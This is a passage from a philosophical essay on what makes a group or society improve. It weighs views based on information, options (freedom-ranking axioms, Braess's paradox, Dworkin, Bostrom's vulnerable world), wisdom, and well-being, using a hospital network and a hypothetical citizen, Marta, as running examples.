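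Someone who thinks that more information is an improvement has to say whose information counts. If the members' information counts, a cascade that makes nearly every radiologist more accurate is an improvement, even though it makes their joint verdict worse. If the group's information counts, keeping members less informed can sometimes be an improvement, at least for a while, as when radiologists read a scan separately before they discuss it. The second answer is more plausible for a hospital, because a patient needs the network to reach the right diagnosis and benefits from a doctor's accuracy only if it contributes to that diagnosis. Whether the group or its members matter morally is a separate question.

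## The view that more options are improvement

According to the options view, a group improves when it can choose to do more things than it could before. When the hospital network starts offering care at home, for example, its patients gain an option, even if none of them takes it and the network's diagnoses are no better than last year's.

Geoff Mulgan, who defines collective intelligence as the capacity to make good decisions, holds a version of this view. In an excerpt from his book *Big Mind* in Nautilus, his test of a better civilisation is whether people, "separately and together, are able to generate and make better choices". A society therefore has to come up with new options and choose well among them, which Mulgan thinks takes wisdom as much as science.

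In *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), John Dewey wrote that growth itself is the only moral end. He meant that people and societies have no final goal, and that what matters is that they keep learning and developing. In *Experience and Education* (1938), he admitted that a person can also grow as a burglar, and he proposed asking whether such growth allows or prevents further growth in other directions. Burglary usually prevents it, because burglars go to prison and lose people's trust. But a burglar who is never caught, and who spends the money on books and travel, might still pass Dewey's test.

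The physicist Heinz von Foerster helped found cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He put the view most bluntly in an "ethical imperative", which he discussed in a Paris lecture, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991): "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." Pangaro, in *Invitation to Recursioning*, says that people often misquote this as advice to increase the number of options, a word von Foerster disliked because it suggested many arbitrary alternatives. *Undeciding the Decidable* offers another reading, that people should make more decisions, not have more possibilities to choose between. A hospital would follow that advice by asking whether it should keep its old routines, rather than by adding dishes to its lunch menu.

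These thinkers want more than a large number of options, but they still need a way to judge whether one set of options is better than another. That depends on why options are worth having.

### Why options are worth having

The simplest reason to want another option is that it may be better than the ones you have. Ferreira's *Freedom counts* describes the standard approach in economics, which values a set of options by the best option in it. By this measure, a patient who prefers surgery to tablets gains nothing when a hospital offers her tablets as well.

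This assumes that she knows what she will want. In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied people who don't, and *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik 2001) explains his result. Suppose a seriously ill patient must decide now which kinds of care to keep available for later. She thinks there is a 70% chance she will want to be at home and a 30% chance she will want to be in hospital. The numbers measure how good each outcome would be for her.

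| What she can choose later | If she wants home (70%) | If she wants hospital (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home only | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Hospital only | 4 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Either | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Keeping the hospital available is worth 2.4 to her, although she will probably never use it. In general, the value of an option set A is:

V(A) = Σ p(s) × [max over x in A of u(x, s)]

Here, s is a state of mind she might be in later, p(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how good option x would be for her in that state. Having more options then helps protect her if her preferences change.

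Options can also insure against losing other options. Barberà and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where some dishes on the menu may have run out. If a hospital's only suitable drug has a 10% chance of running out, stocking a second drug with the same independent risk cuts the chance of having neither to 1%. The second drug helps much less if both come from the same factory.

Some people think options are also valuable for their own sake. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If only the best option matters, she is no better off with many careers open to her than with only engineering. Amartya Sen makes a similar point about two people who go without food, one because he has none and the other because his religion tells him to fast. Sen thinks the second person is better off because he could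 have eaten. If fasting and starving count as different outcomes, it is because one person had a choice.

It is hard to tell from people's behaviour which of these reasons they have. Kreps proved that if someone never prefers a set of options to a larger set that contains it, and her preferences meet one technical condition, she ranks sets exactly as if she were unsure of her future preferences. Someone who values choice for its own sake can therefore rank sets the same way as someone who wants more options because she doesn't know what she will prefer later.

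### Three axioms that lead to counting

To find out how much freedom an option set offers, one might start with rules that seem obvious. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
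3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They also assumed that the ranking is transitive, so if one set is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. The only ranking that fits these assumptions orders sets by how many options they contain.

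To see why, suppose one commuter can take the train or cycle, and another can drive a red car or a blue car. By the first axiom, the train alone offers as much freedom as the red car alone. By the third, they remain equal when the bicycle is added to both, so {train, bicycle} equals {red car, bicycle}. The bicycle alone also equals the blue car alone, so adding the red car to both makes {red car, bicycle} equal to {red car, blue car}. The two commuters are therefore equally free. Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that all sets with the same number of options are equal. By the second axiom, two options offer more freedom than one, and the third extends this to larger sets, so every extra option counts as a gain.

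The result is absurd. A choice between two cars that differ only in colour is worth less than a choice between a train and a bicycle, but the counting rule ranks them equally, and it ranks the cars higher once a green one is added. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the rule "naive". The third axiom is part of the problem, since a red car adds far less than a train for someone who already has a blue car.

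Foster shows that the first axiom is even more responsible for reducing the ranking to counting. He weakens the second axiom to require only that an extra option do no harm, and drops the part of the third about removing options. The only rankings left are those that count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. With a limit of three, for example, three cars are as good as three hundred. An inspector who treats all single options as equal ignores everything about them except their number, so she can do little except count them.

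### Deciding which options count

Sen objects to the first axiom with an example about going home from the office. In one case his only option is to hop home on one leg, and in the other it is to walk normally. He thinks it absurd to call himself equally free in both cases. He concludes that the "idea of effective freedom cannot be disassociated from our preferences".

But judging options by a person's own preferences means that if a village has taught Jill that women should not want to be engineers, closing engineering to her counts as no loss to her. In 1982 Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested instead that an option matters if some reasonable person in her position would choose it over everything else in the set. Engineering then counts even if Jill has learned not to want it, but hopping home doesn't.

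Changing the counting rule to count only options that a reasonable person could choose can go wrong, as a dental example of Sugden's shows. A patient can choose between a painful operation and one with side effects. Reasonable people could choose either, so both count. If the dentist then offers an operation with neither drawback, every reasonable patient will choose it, and the number of options that count falls from two to one. By this rule the patient has become less free, although she is plainly better off.

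Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, study a rule that avoids this. It combines the two sets being compared, finds the options that still matter in the combined set, and asks which of the original sets has more of them. The new operation then beats the two old ones, because neither old one matters once the new one is available. But Puppe and Xu show that this ranking can be circular. Suppose one clinic offers three old painkillers, a second offers two kinds of exercise therapy, and a third offers one new painkiller that every reasonable patient prefers to the old ones. For each kind of exercise therapy, some reasonable patients would choose it over any painkiller. The first clinic beats the second by three to two, the second beats the third by two to one, and the third beats the first by one to nil.

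A more cautious rule, which Foster calls effective freedom, ranks one set at least as high as another only if every person with reasonable preferences could do at least as well with the first. The clinic with the new painkiller ranks above the clinic with the three old ones, and neither can be compared with the exercise clinic. This is a partial order, like the task-by-task comparison of hospital networks, and its rankings can't form a cycle. The rule never ranks a set below one of its own subsets. Somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable, though, and that person has a lot of influence over the result.

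Another fix is to measure how different the options are. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares option sets by their range. If a doctor can prescribe 10 or 30 milligrams of a drug, adding a 20-milligram tablet increases the number of options without widening the range. This handles the red and blue cars well, but adding a lethal dose would widen the range more than adding any useful one. Diversity is a good reason to prefer one set of worthwhile options to another, but we still have to judge whether the options are worthwhile.

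### A paradox about choice for its own sake

The reasonable-person test also raises a difficulty for people who value choice for its own sake. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson, 2019) illustrates it with insurance. A person might be able to buy insurance, go without it, or get it free. Reasonable people disagree about whether to buy it or go without, but all would prefer to get it free.

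Gustafsson argues that freedom of choice has no value for its own sake, though it may still be very useful. If it did have such value, a person who can buy insurance or go without would have more valuable freedom than someone forced to buy it. Adding free insurance to her options should not reduce that value. But no reasonable person would then take either of the other two options, so they add nothing, and she has no more valuable freedom than someone forced to take free insurance. It follows that being forced to take free insurance offers more valuable freedom of choice than being forced to buy it. That can't be right, because neither situation offers any choice.

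Thomas Hurka would say that even the bad options add something. He thinks that agency, the power to shape what happens, is valuable in itself, and that a person with ten options exercises more of it because she rejects the other nine when she chooses one. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss lets her cut her own salary by any amount she likes. She can now reject many possible pay cuts, but it is hard to see what she has gained.

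A better response is that adding an option can reduce the value of choosing. Barberà and colleagues describe one reason to value choice, which goes back to John Stuart Mill: making difficult choices develops people's judgment. Choosing between a good apple and a rotten one doesn't do this. Free insurance makes a hard choice easy, so it may remove a chance to exercise judgment while leaving the person better off. Gustafsson would say that this makes choice useful for developing judgment, not valuable in itself. Someone could answer that working out how to live is part of a good life and not just training for it. On that account, choice can have final value, but adding options doesn't always increase that value.

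### A road that slows everyone down

The cases so far involve one person deciding alone. In a group, what one person gets from an option often depends on what everyone else does. For example, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can make every driver's journey longer.

In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, and each can go through town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B reverses the order, with a wide road from Start to B and a narrow one from B to End. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 20 minutes on a narrow road and 45 on a wide one, for a total of 65 minutes.

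Now the council builds a link from A to B that takes no time to drive. Even if all 4,000 drivers use the narrow road from Start to A, it takes only 40 minutes, which is faster than the wide road to B. From A, the link and the second narrow road also take at most 40 minutes, which is faster than the wide road to End. So everyone takes both narrow roads, and every trip lasts 80 minutes, while a driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

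A person can usually ignore an option she doesn't want, but no driver can make the others ignore the link. The economist Kaushik Basu, whose work Barberà and colleagues discuss, pointed out that when results depend on several people's actions, it is unclear what any one person's options are. This suggests a way to defend the options view. If "reach End in 65 minutes" was one of each driver's options, then the link removed it, and the drivers' option sets did not simply grow. That is a fair description, but it makes the view much harder to use, because the council can no longer tell whether it has given people more options by looking at what it has built and has to predict what everyone will do.

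The drivers as a group have gained something, because they could all agree to avoid the link or use it sparingly. The best plan sends 500 drivers over the link each day, which takes them 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 take 67.5 minutes on the old routes. If they took turns, each driver would average about 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the council built the link. The link could therefore save drivers an average of about 19 seconds a trip, but without an agreement it adds 15 minutes.

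### Options that harm people who refuse them

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that an option can harm someone just by being available. Pomona College's teaching notes, *Dworkin on Choice*, describe the assumption he rejects, which is that an extra option helps people who want it and can't hurt people who don't, because nobody has to take it.

One of his cases is prenatal testing for conditions such as Down's syndrome. According to Pomona College's notes, these tests, together with laws that allow abortion, have made having a child with such a condition more a matter of choice. Parents who would never end a pregnancy for this reason may now have to explain themselves to relatives, and other people may be less willing to help them because they "could have avoided it". Refusing the test would not return them to a time when nobody would have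 thought of blaming them.

Many other parents are glad to have the test, so the example doesn't show that the option is bad overall. Some of the harm comes from how people treat the parents, and a society could treat them better, for instance by guaranteeing support for every disabled child. But parents may still hold themselves responsible, which no law can prevent.

Options can also weaken someone's bargaining position. A robber has less reason to threaten a night clerk who can't open the safe, so the clerk would rather not have the combination. A shop may even put up a sign saying that the clerk can't open the safe.

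Dworkin also mentions the effort of deciding, and psychologists have tested whether too many options discourage people from choosing. In a 2000 study, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting booth in a shop. About 30% of the customers who stopped when it displayed 6 jams went on to buy one, compared with 3% when it displayed 24. But when Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined 50 experiments in 2010, the average effect of having more options was almost zero, because extra options helped in some experiments and did harm in others. *Harmful Options* suggests that options can also burden people with the effort of resisting temptation, and cites an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests. The evidence for that kind of effect is now much weaker, since 23 laboratories tried to reproduce it in 2016 and found almost nothing. Responsibility and other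 people's reactions are stronger grounds for Dworkin's conclusion than mental fatigue.

### One destructive option in many hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers a much larger loss than the 15 minutes each driver lost. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people first become much better at preventing misuse and cooperating across the world.

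Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear weapons. They need materials that are very hard to produce, so only states have built them. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery. Suppose a million people could make one, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. With ten million people, it is more than 99.99%, so a city would almost certainly be destroyed even though nearly all of them would choose not to use the weapon.

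By the counting rule, each of those people has gained an option. Even on the standard approach in economics, the new option leaves nobody worse off as long as she can ignore it. Both rules assume that the person whose options grow is the one who chooses among them. Foster notes that someone whose mortal enemy would choose for her should prefer the set whose worst option is least bad, and extra options could only hurt her. A society is partly in that position when enough people have a sufficiently destructive option, because the person most willing to cause harm chooses for everybody.

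Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, and nobody has drawn a black ball so far. New options can also protect people, as vaccines do. His argument still refutes the claim that spreading options always improves a society, since one black-ball weapon could do more harm than any number of better restaurants and careers could make up for. The remedies he considers, such as much closer surveillance and stronger world government, would also take away options, and he warns that a tyrant could misuse them.

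### The power to close options

Supporters of the options view have a good reply to the road example. The drivers did worse because they lacked an option, the power to bind themselves to an agreement. If the council could close the link, or limit how many people used it, the drivers would do at least as well as before. Similarly, a fishing village whose boats get better at catching fish can avoid emptying the sea if it can enforce a catch limit. A ban on a dangerous weapon takes one option away from everyone, but it may preserve nearly all their others.

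This reply explains why a group's institutions matter. A society that can make and keep agreements can safely accept many options that would ruin one that can't. But the reply doesn't show that more options are always better. A promise works only if it is hard to break, so the people who make it have to give up an option, at least for a while. If any driver can get permission to use the closed road by asking, everyone will ask, and the trips will take 80 minutes again.

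The power to bind can also do harm. A majority may close options that only a minority wants, and one generation may settle questions that later generations would rather decide for themselves. Kreps's argument about insurance gives a society some reason to prefer restrictions it can lift later, since it can't be sure what its members will come to want. The society has to weigh this against the risk that they will lift a restriction just when they need it most.

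A modest form of the options view survives these objections. People are usually better off with another option if they might reasonably want it, it differs in some important way from what they already have, and having it does not lead others to treat them worse. A group usually gains from another option if its members can also agree on how to use it and enforce that agreement. This explains why a town with good schools, several employers and a railway station is generally a better place to live than one with a single factory. But the view relies on a judgment about what people might reasonably want, and someone who adds options without making that judgment may only be adding trivial ones, such as more colours of car.

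## The view that a collective improves only by becoming wiser

On the wisdom view, a group that becomes more capable, better informed or freer to choose improves only if it is also wise enough to use those gains well. Wisdom here means the ability to get the important things right, including which aims to have. Adding worthwhile options also takes wisdom, because someone has to judge which options are worthwhile.

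The view draws on Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves. He praises it if the goal is noble and otherwise calls it "mere smartness". A clever bad man can reason correctly, get what he wanted and end up with a great evil. The insurer that used the hospital network's skill to refuse cover to people about to fall ill was clever in this sense.

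Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a good target. Strictly, Aristotle says good character gives us the right target and practical wisdom finds the means. But he also thinks nobody can be practically wise without being good, because vice distorts people's view of what is worth doing. This makes wisdom different from skill. A surgeon who botches an operation on purpose may be more skilled than one who botches it by accident, but he is not wiser.

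Bostrom describes a modern example in a passage that Rufus Pollock copied into his notes on *Superintelligence*. An organisation's staff can run most kinds of business and invent most kinds of technology, but they get a few big questions wrong. They might, for instance, neglect existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. The organisation grows explosively for a short time and then collapses.

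Bostrom has good reason to keep intelligence separate from wisdom and goodness, though one might object that such an organisation can't really be intelligent. If "intelligent" also meant wise and good, we could no longer ask whether a group that is brilliant at inventing things also takes sensible precautions, which is often what we most need to know.

His example shows that capability without wisdom can end in disaster, but not that wisdom is the only improvement. A foolish government that vaccinates children against smallpox still saves their lives. A defender of the wisdom view might reply, as Russell argues in *Knowledge and Wisdom*, that every gain in knowledge and skill helps us achieve our purposes, so it also lets us do more harm if our purposes are unwise. The vaccine is good for the children either way, but whether the society is better off in the long run depends on what else it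 does with its knowledge of biology. The wisdom view is therefore more plausible as a claim about how a society fares over its whole history than as a claim about each change.

### What a wise group would have to know

Most philosophers who write about wisdom agree that it has to do with living well, but they disagree about what a wise person needs to know. Robert Nozick's long list from 1989, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), includes the most important goals in life, ways to reach them without sacrificing too much, the dangers on the way, the limits we have to accept, and when we have achieved a goal well enough. By this standard, a wise hospital network needs to know how to find tumours, but also when it is screening enough people, which deaths it can't prevent, and whether to spend its next million on scanners or on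 care at home. Bostrom's organisation knew almost every means to its goals but overlooked the dangers.

Sharon Ryan thinks a wise person can have false beliefs. She requires well-justified beliefs about how to live and about valuable academic subjects, very few unjustified beliefs, and a commitment to living well. The astronomer Ptolemy was wrong about the solar system but had good reasons for his beliefs, and requiring true beliefs would exclude almost all the wise people of the distant past. A group's beliefs are, roughly, the claims it acts on, such as the treatment guidelines a network gives its doctors. On Ryan's account, a wise group would need good evidence for nearly all of them. Using a treatment that the best trials supported wouldn't count against the network if the treatment later turned out to be harmful, but keeping one out of habit would.

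Grimm (2014) argues in *Wisdom* that a wise person must know three things: what is important for well-being, where they stand in relation to it, and how to get it. He says that if the well-being is a community's, a wise person must know how close the community is to flourishing. By the second requirement, a husband is foolish if he rightly thinks that a loving marriage matters but wrongly thinks he has one. A network is foolish in the same way if its directors care about patients' dignity but don't know that the night staff ignore the call bells.

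Ryan and Grimm disagree about whether a sage who unknowingly lives in a computer simulation can be wise. Ryan thinks he can be, because he reasons well. Grimm thinks he falls short, because he wrongly believes he has friends. A network that reasons carefully from figures that a faulty computer has been garbling for years is in much the same position. Ryan's account is useful for deciding whether to blame the network's directors, but Grimm's is better for deciding whether the network has improved, because its patients need it to know how they really are.

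Nicholas Maxwell applies the idea to a whole society's way of learning. Maxwell, in an essay also called *Wisdom*, defines wisdom as the capacity to realise what is of value in life, for oneself and others, and argues that universities should aim at this and not just at knowledge. He starts with four rules for solving any problem:

1. State the basic problem clearly.
2. Propose possible solutions and criticise them.
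3. Where necessary, break the problem into smaller, specialised ones.
4. Keep the specialised work connected to the basic problem.

Maxwell says our basic problems are problems of living, such as poverty, illness and war, and people solve them by acting differently. Universities follow the third rule very well but neglect the other three, like a hospital network with forty specialised laboratories where nobody is responsible for asking what patients most need. As a result, he argues, people gain the power to act without learning to act wisely. Science made modern industry and medicine possible, and these in turn made global warming and rapid population growth possible.

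His argument assumes that the basic purpose of academic work is to promote human welfare, which someone who values understanding for its own sake can reject. In his main example, he says we already know that burning coal and oil will lead to disaster and what we need to do about it, but have failed to act. If so, the obstacle may lie in politics and people's interests, and reforming universities might not remove it.

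### How psychologists measure wisdom

Maxwell also thinks studying wisdom scientifically is a seriously inadequate response to the world's problems, but the research does give the word a more definite meaning. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann and colleagues, 2020) sets out the "common wisdom model", which came from a July 2019 meeting in Toronto where wisdom researchers met to settle their disagreements. The model treats wisdom as the morally grounded use of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, to reason and solve problems. The essay *notes on wisdom* lists the abilities involved: adapting to the context, considering different perspectives, balancing opposing views, and recognising the limits of one's understanding. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, want to add the ability to work out what other people think and feel.

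*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) illustrates wise reasoning with a letter to an advice columnist. A woman wants her husband to stop showing political news clips to their guests. If she reasoned wisely, she might begin by admitting that she may not know why he does it. She would also consider that he may lose interest after the election, and look for an arrangement that suits him and their friends. An intelligent but self-centred approach would be to collect evidence against him, which would probably make things worse.

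According to Grossmann and Brienza's review, people's scores for wise reasoning are only weakly related to their scores on intelligence tests. Large studies have found no positive link between intelligence and well-being. But Americans with a wiser outlook, who were humbler about what they knew, recognised that the world changes and considered other perspectives, gained in positive emotions and life satisfaction over 20 years. This link isn't true by definition, because Grossmann and Brienza define wisdom only by how people reason, not by whether they are happy or good. Still, such people may have had better marriages or jobs to begin with, and a study of individuals can't show that a wiser society is a happier one.

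The philosopher Jason Swartwood doubts that psychologists are measuring wisdom at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards wisdom as an ideal and thinks that empirical research alone can't tell us what the ideal requires. Considering other people's perspectives and adapting to the context aren't enough to make someone wise, since a good confidence trickster does both.

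In the excerpt from *Big Mind* in Nautilus, Geoff Mulgan reports that older writings from different civilisations contain surprisingly similar ideas of wisdom. These include taking a long view, making ethics part of every decision, and attending to the details of a case rather than just applying rules. Wise people also see beyond themselves and their own group, like a mayor who remembers that her city is part of a country. In *Loops for Wisdom*, Mulgan (2021) adds calm and detachment, but warns that the old texts make wisdom seem to belong only to bearded men on mountains. He thinks that wisdom about something like a pandemic also takes many kinds of knowledge and much argument.

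### Whether "wiser is better" says anything

Suppose a health minister says that the network will improve only by becoming wiser. Asked what that means, she says the network must get the important things right, and by important things she means the ones that would make the network better. She has told us only that the network will be better if it does what makes it better. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates makes a similar complaint about people who say that the good is knowledge but, when asked what it is knowledge of, can only answer that it is knowledge of the good.

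The more goodness we include in the definition of wisdom, the emptier the claim that "wiser is better" becomes. For Aristotle, a wise group could not have bad aims, so the claim is close to true by definition. Dennis Whitcomb, whose work the encyclopedia entry discusses, thinks that a deeply evil person could be wise. So could a severely depressed man who knows how to live well but no longer cares about doing so, and he could still give excellent advice. If Whitcomb is right, an insurer might understand better than anyone what makes patients' lives go well and use that wisdom to exploit them. "Wiser is better" would then be a substantive claim, but it would sometimes be false.

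A defender could point out that a theory can leave a question open and still have content. Grimm doesn't say what well-being consists of, and he compares his account to the theory that knowledge must come from reliable methods, which leaves others to find out which methods are reliable. His account still implies that a network that knows nothing about how its patients are faring isn't wise, whatever well-being turns out to be. But it doesn't settle whether a network that prolongs life even when this means great pain is wiser than one that doesn't. Answering that requires an account of what makes a life go well.

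Another way to define wisdom is by what a wise group does before it acts. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, a paper about AI systems, describes intelligence as pursuing a given goal and wisdom as asking whether to pursue it at all. Whether enough intelligence would lead a group to ask this anyway is a separate dispute. Chang proposes that a system should first make clear how far ahead it is looking, whose interests it is counting and which losses it couldn't undo. A man who takes painkillers for a bad back stops the pain, but he may also be hiding an injury that is getting worse.

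A hospital board could go through the same checks before closing a ward, and outsiders could see whether it had done so. The checks would help the board avoid forgetting something important, but it could still give a patient's life less weight than a parking space. Russell puts a sense of proportion first among the parts of wisdom, and he takes this to mean giving every important factor its due weight. But we already need to know a lot about what is good to know how much weight each factor is due.

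### Judging wisdom before the results are in

Mindhive's *Geoff Mulgan* quotes a draft in which Mulgan says that we can truly recognise wisdom only "in retrospect, or from a distance". This would make the wisdom view hard to use, since a society has to choose its course before it knows the results.

Hindsight can also mislead. Suppose a network can spend £2 million on protective equipment that would save it £50 million if an epidemic came in the next ten years, and the chance of one is 10%. The expected saving is £5 million, so buying the equipment is sensible. But there is a 90% chance that no epidemic comes, and then a network that bought nothing is £2 million richer than one that bought the equipment, and looks wiser.

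The verdict may also change with time. Chang retells a Taoist story about a farmer whose horse runs away and then comes back with several others. His son breaks a leg riding one of them, and the injury later saves him from conscription. Each time, the neighbours call it good or bad luck, and the farmer says "Maybe." In the 1950s, Russell gave medicine as an example of knowledge without wisdom, writing that it had saved so many infants that the most populous parts of the world no longer had enough food. World food production has since grown faster than the population, so saving the infants now looks much wiser than he suggested.

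A better method is to judge a group by how well it reasoned from what it knew, and to look at many decisions together. Mulgan recommends that groups think in loops: predict what an action will do, act, compare the result with the prediction, and learn from the difference. Outsiders can then check the predictions. For example, if a network gave each of a hundred unrelated dangers a 10% chance, about ten should have happened.

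But a feedback loop corrects only the mistakes a group looks for. A network that tracks only revenue will learn to raise revenue. The encyclopedia entry reports a related worry from the philosopher Matt Stichter, that people need feedback to develop a skill and it is hard to tell whether we are getting moral questions right. A group also cannot learn from a disaster that destroys it, which is the kind of danger Bostrom's organisation neglected. The organisation would have had to work out the danger in advance or learn from smaller accidents.

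### Wise groups with few wise members

Mulgan thinks wisdom is more often collective than individual, because people depend heavily on what others know. He also thinks a society needs more than a few wise leaders. In the best societies, he says, ordinary people question false claims, give others the benefit of the doubt and try to understand before they blame. He compares these habits to dark matter, because nobody sees them directly but they have effects everywhere.

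Aristotle asks why we shouldn't simply obey wise people, just as we follow a doctor's advice without studying medicine. He answers that a good person chooses good acts for their own sake, and someone who only follows orders does not. That is a reasonable answer about a person's character, but for a group the results may matter more. A hospital can treat its patients well even if most of its staff follow wise rules that they don't fully understand. This arrangement is weak when circumstances change, because people who don't know what a rule is for can't tell when to break it.

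Some evidence suggests that good rules can make up for a shortage of wise people. Grossmann and Brienza report that a person's wisdom varies from day to day at least as much as average wisdom varies from person to person. A network might therefore gain more by helping ordinary people decide as they would on their better days than by searching for exceptionally wise people. It could require written reasons for major decisions, an overnight delay before irreversible ones, and someone to argue the patients' side.

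Conversely, ten wise directors can run a foolish network if each sees a danger and assumes another is dealing with it. So a group can be much wiser or much less wise than its typical member. But it probably needs some wise members, since somebody has to write the rules and notice when they stop working.

### Whether wisdom accumulates

In the Nautilus excerpt, Mulgan observes that science, art and literature have made cumulative progress, but that recent thinkers have not surpassed the wisdom of the Buddha, Jesus and Lao Tzu. If wisdom has not advanced in 2,000 years, then on the wisdom view humanity has not yet improved in that time, despite its gains in collective intelligence.

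Aristotle suggests why wisdom might be hard to accumulate. He says young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because wisdom depends on familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to acquire. A student can learn in a term some mathematics that took centuries to discover, but nobody learns to comfort a dying patient that way. Each generation therefore has to start acquiring wisdom almost from the beginning.

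Mulgan's comparison is weak evidence, though. He compares recent thinkers with the most admired teachers of the ancient world, who helped form our idea of wisdom and are therefore very hard to surpass. The article *Grimm Wisdom* adds that Jesus, the Buddha and Confucius held conflicting views, so if wisdom requires knowledge, they may not all have been wise. Even if nobody has surpassed them as teachers, far more people may now follow their advice.

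Changes in how societies behave are better evidence, and some count against the claim that wisdom has not increased. Mulgan himself mentions falling violence and growing empathy. Bostrom, in another passage in Pollock's notes, points out that medieval Europeans watched torture as entertainment, that sixteenth-century Parisians enjoyed burning cats, and that the law in the American South once fully supported slavery. If wisdom includes having the right aims, and these practices were wrong, societies that gave them up became wiser in at least that respect.

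Life Itself's *Bridging the Wisdom Gap* argues instead that technological power has outgrown our wisdom, and cites the growing climate and mental health crises as evidence. But the gap can widen even while wisdom grows. A driver who becomes twice as careful may still be in more danger if his car becomes five times as fast. So even if the crises show that we aren't wise enough for our present powers, we may still be wiser than our ancestors.

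People who think wisdom has stood still should say in advance what would change their minds. One possible test is how long governments take to act after scientists identify a serious danger. Doctors warned about leaded petrol from the start, but governments took nearly a century to act. In 1974, chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and by 1987 governments had agreed to limit them. Two cases prove little, and governments have been much slower to act on global warming. But if the delays had shortened across a large and fairly chosen set of dangers, that would be good evidence that societies were becoming wiser.

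Defenders of the wisdom view don't have to oppose greater intelligence. Bostrom describes a civilisation that postpones hazardous technologies, such as synthetic biology and machine intelligence, until it has perfected its education, information technology and collective decision-making. These changes would largely make the civilisation more collectively intelligent, so the advice is mainly about which gains should come first. A hospital network following this advice would learn to track how its patients fare after surgery before buying the equipment to operate on twice as many.

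## The view that improvement means flourishing, and the dispute over whose

On the flourishing view, a gain in intelligence is an improvement only if someone's life goes better as a result. The hospital network could therefore become wise as well as capable without improving in this sense. For example, learning to diagnose a disease that nobody ever caught would not be an improvement.

Much of the support for this view comes from the objections to the others. The insurer that refused cover, the forecast that stopped farmers sharing their harvest and the road that slowed everyone down all seemed bad because people ended up worse off. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that every plausible ethical view holds that well-being matters. Some people go further and accept welfarism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* (2001) defines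 as the view that well-being is the only value. But people who agree that improvement means better lives can still disagree about what a good life is and whose lives count.

### One society, judged four ways

In a hypothetical country, institutions become far more capable over fifty years, while people understand and do less themselves. Marta's grandmother ran a shop, kept its accounts, nursed sick relatives and argued at council meetings. Marta will live ten years longer than her grandmother, with much less pain. Her shopping arrives before she notices she needs it, a clinic adjusts her medicines, and an agency settles local disputes so fairly that nobody holds meetings anymore. She couldn't explain how any of this works, and she has never had to solve a hard problem.

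Whether Marta has the better life depends on the theory of well-being. In 1984 Derek Parfit sorted these theories into three types, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls "now-standard". On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective list theories, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

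A hedonist would probably prefer Marta's life because she has less pain and more years to enjoy, and her ignorance matters only if it makes her feel worse. She may be bored, but a drug that cured boredom would deal with that. Many people think hedonism leaves something out. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank, and he expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. A hedonist can reply that people may refuse only because they are attached to the life they have, which is the bias that the reversal test exposes.

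Marta gets nearly everything she wants, so her life also looks good on a desire theory. But her institutions have shaped what she wants. Parfit described a drug that gives you no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which you can always get. Taking it would add thousands of fulfilled desires to your life without seeming to improve it. He suggested we might count only desires about how our lives go as a whole. Marta's grandmother had such a desire, to manage her own affairs, and would have hated Marta's life. Marta has never thought about whether she wants to manage her own affairs. Some desire theorists would ask what she would want if she knew what she was missing, but the answer depends on how much an informed person would care about understanding things.

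We can't use an objective list to judge improvement until somebody assigns weights to its items. Suppose the list contains four goods, each scored from 0 to 10.

| Good | Grandmother | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 5 | 8 |
| Friendship | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 4 |
| Achievement | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 22 |
| Total if pleasure counts double | 29 | 30 |

The grandmother's life is better if the goods count equally, and Marta's is better if pleasure counts double. Ranking hospital networks by intelligence raised the same difficulty, except that the weights here reflect what matters in a life.

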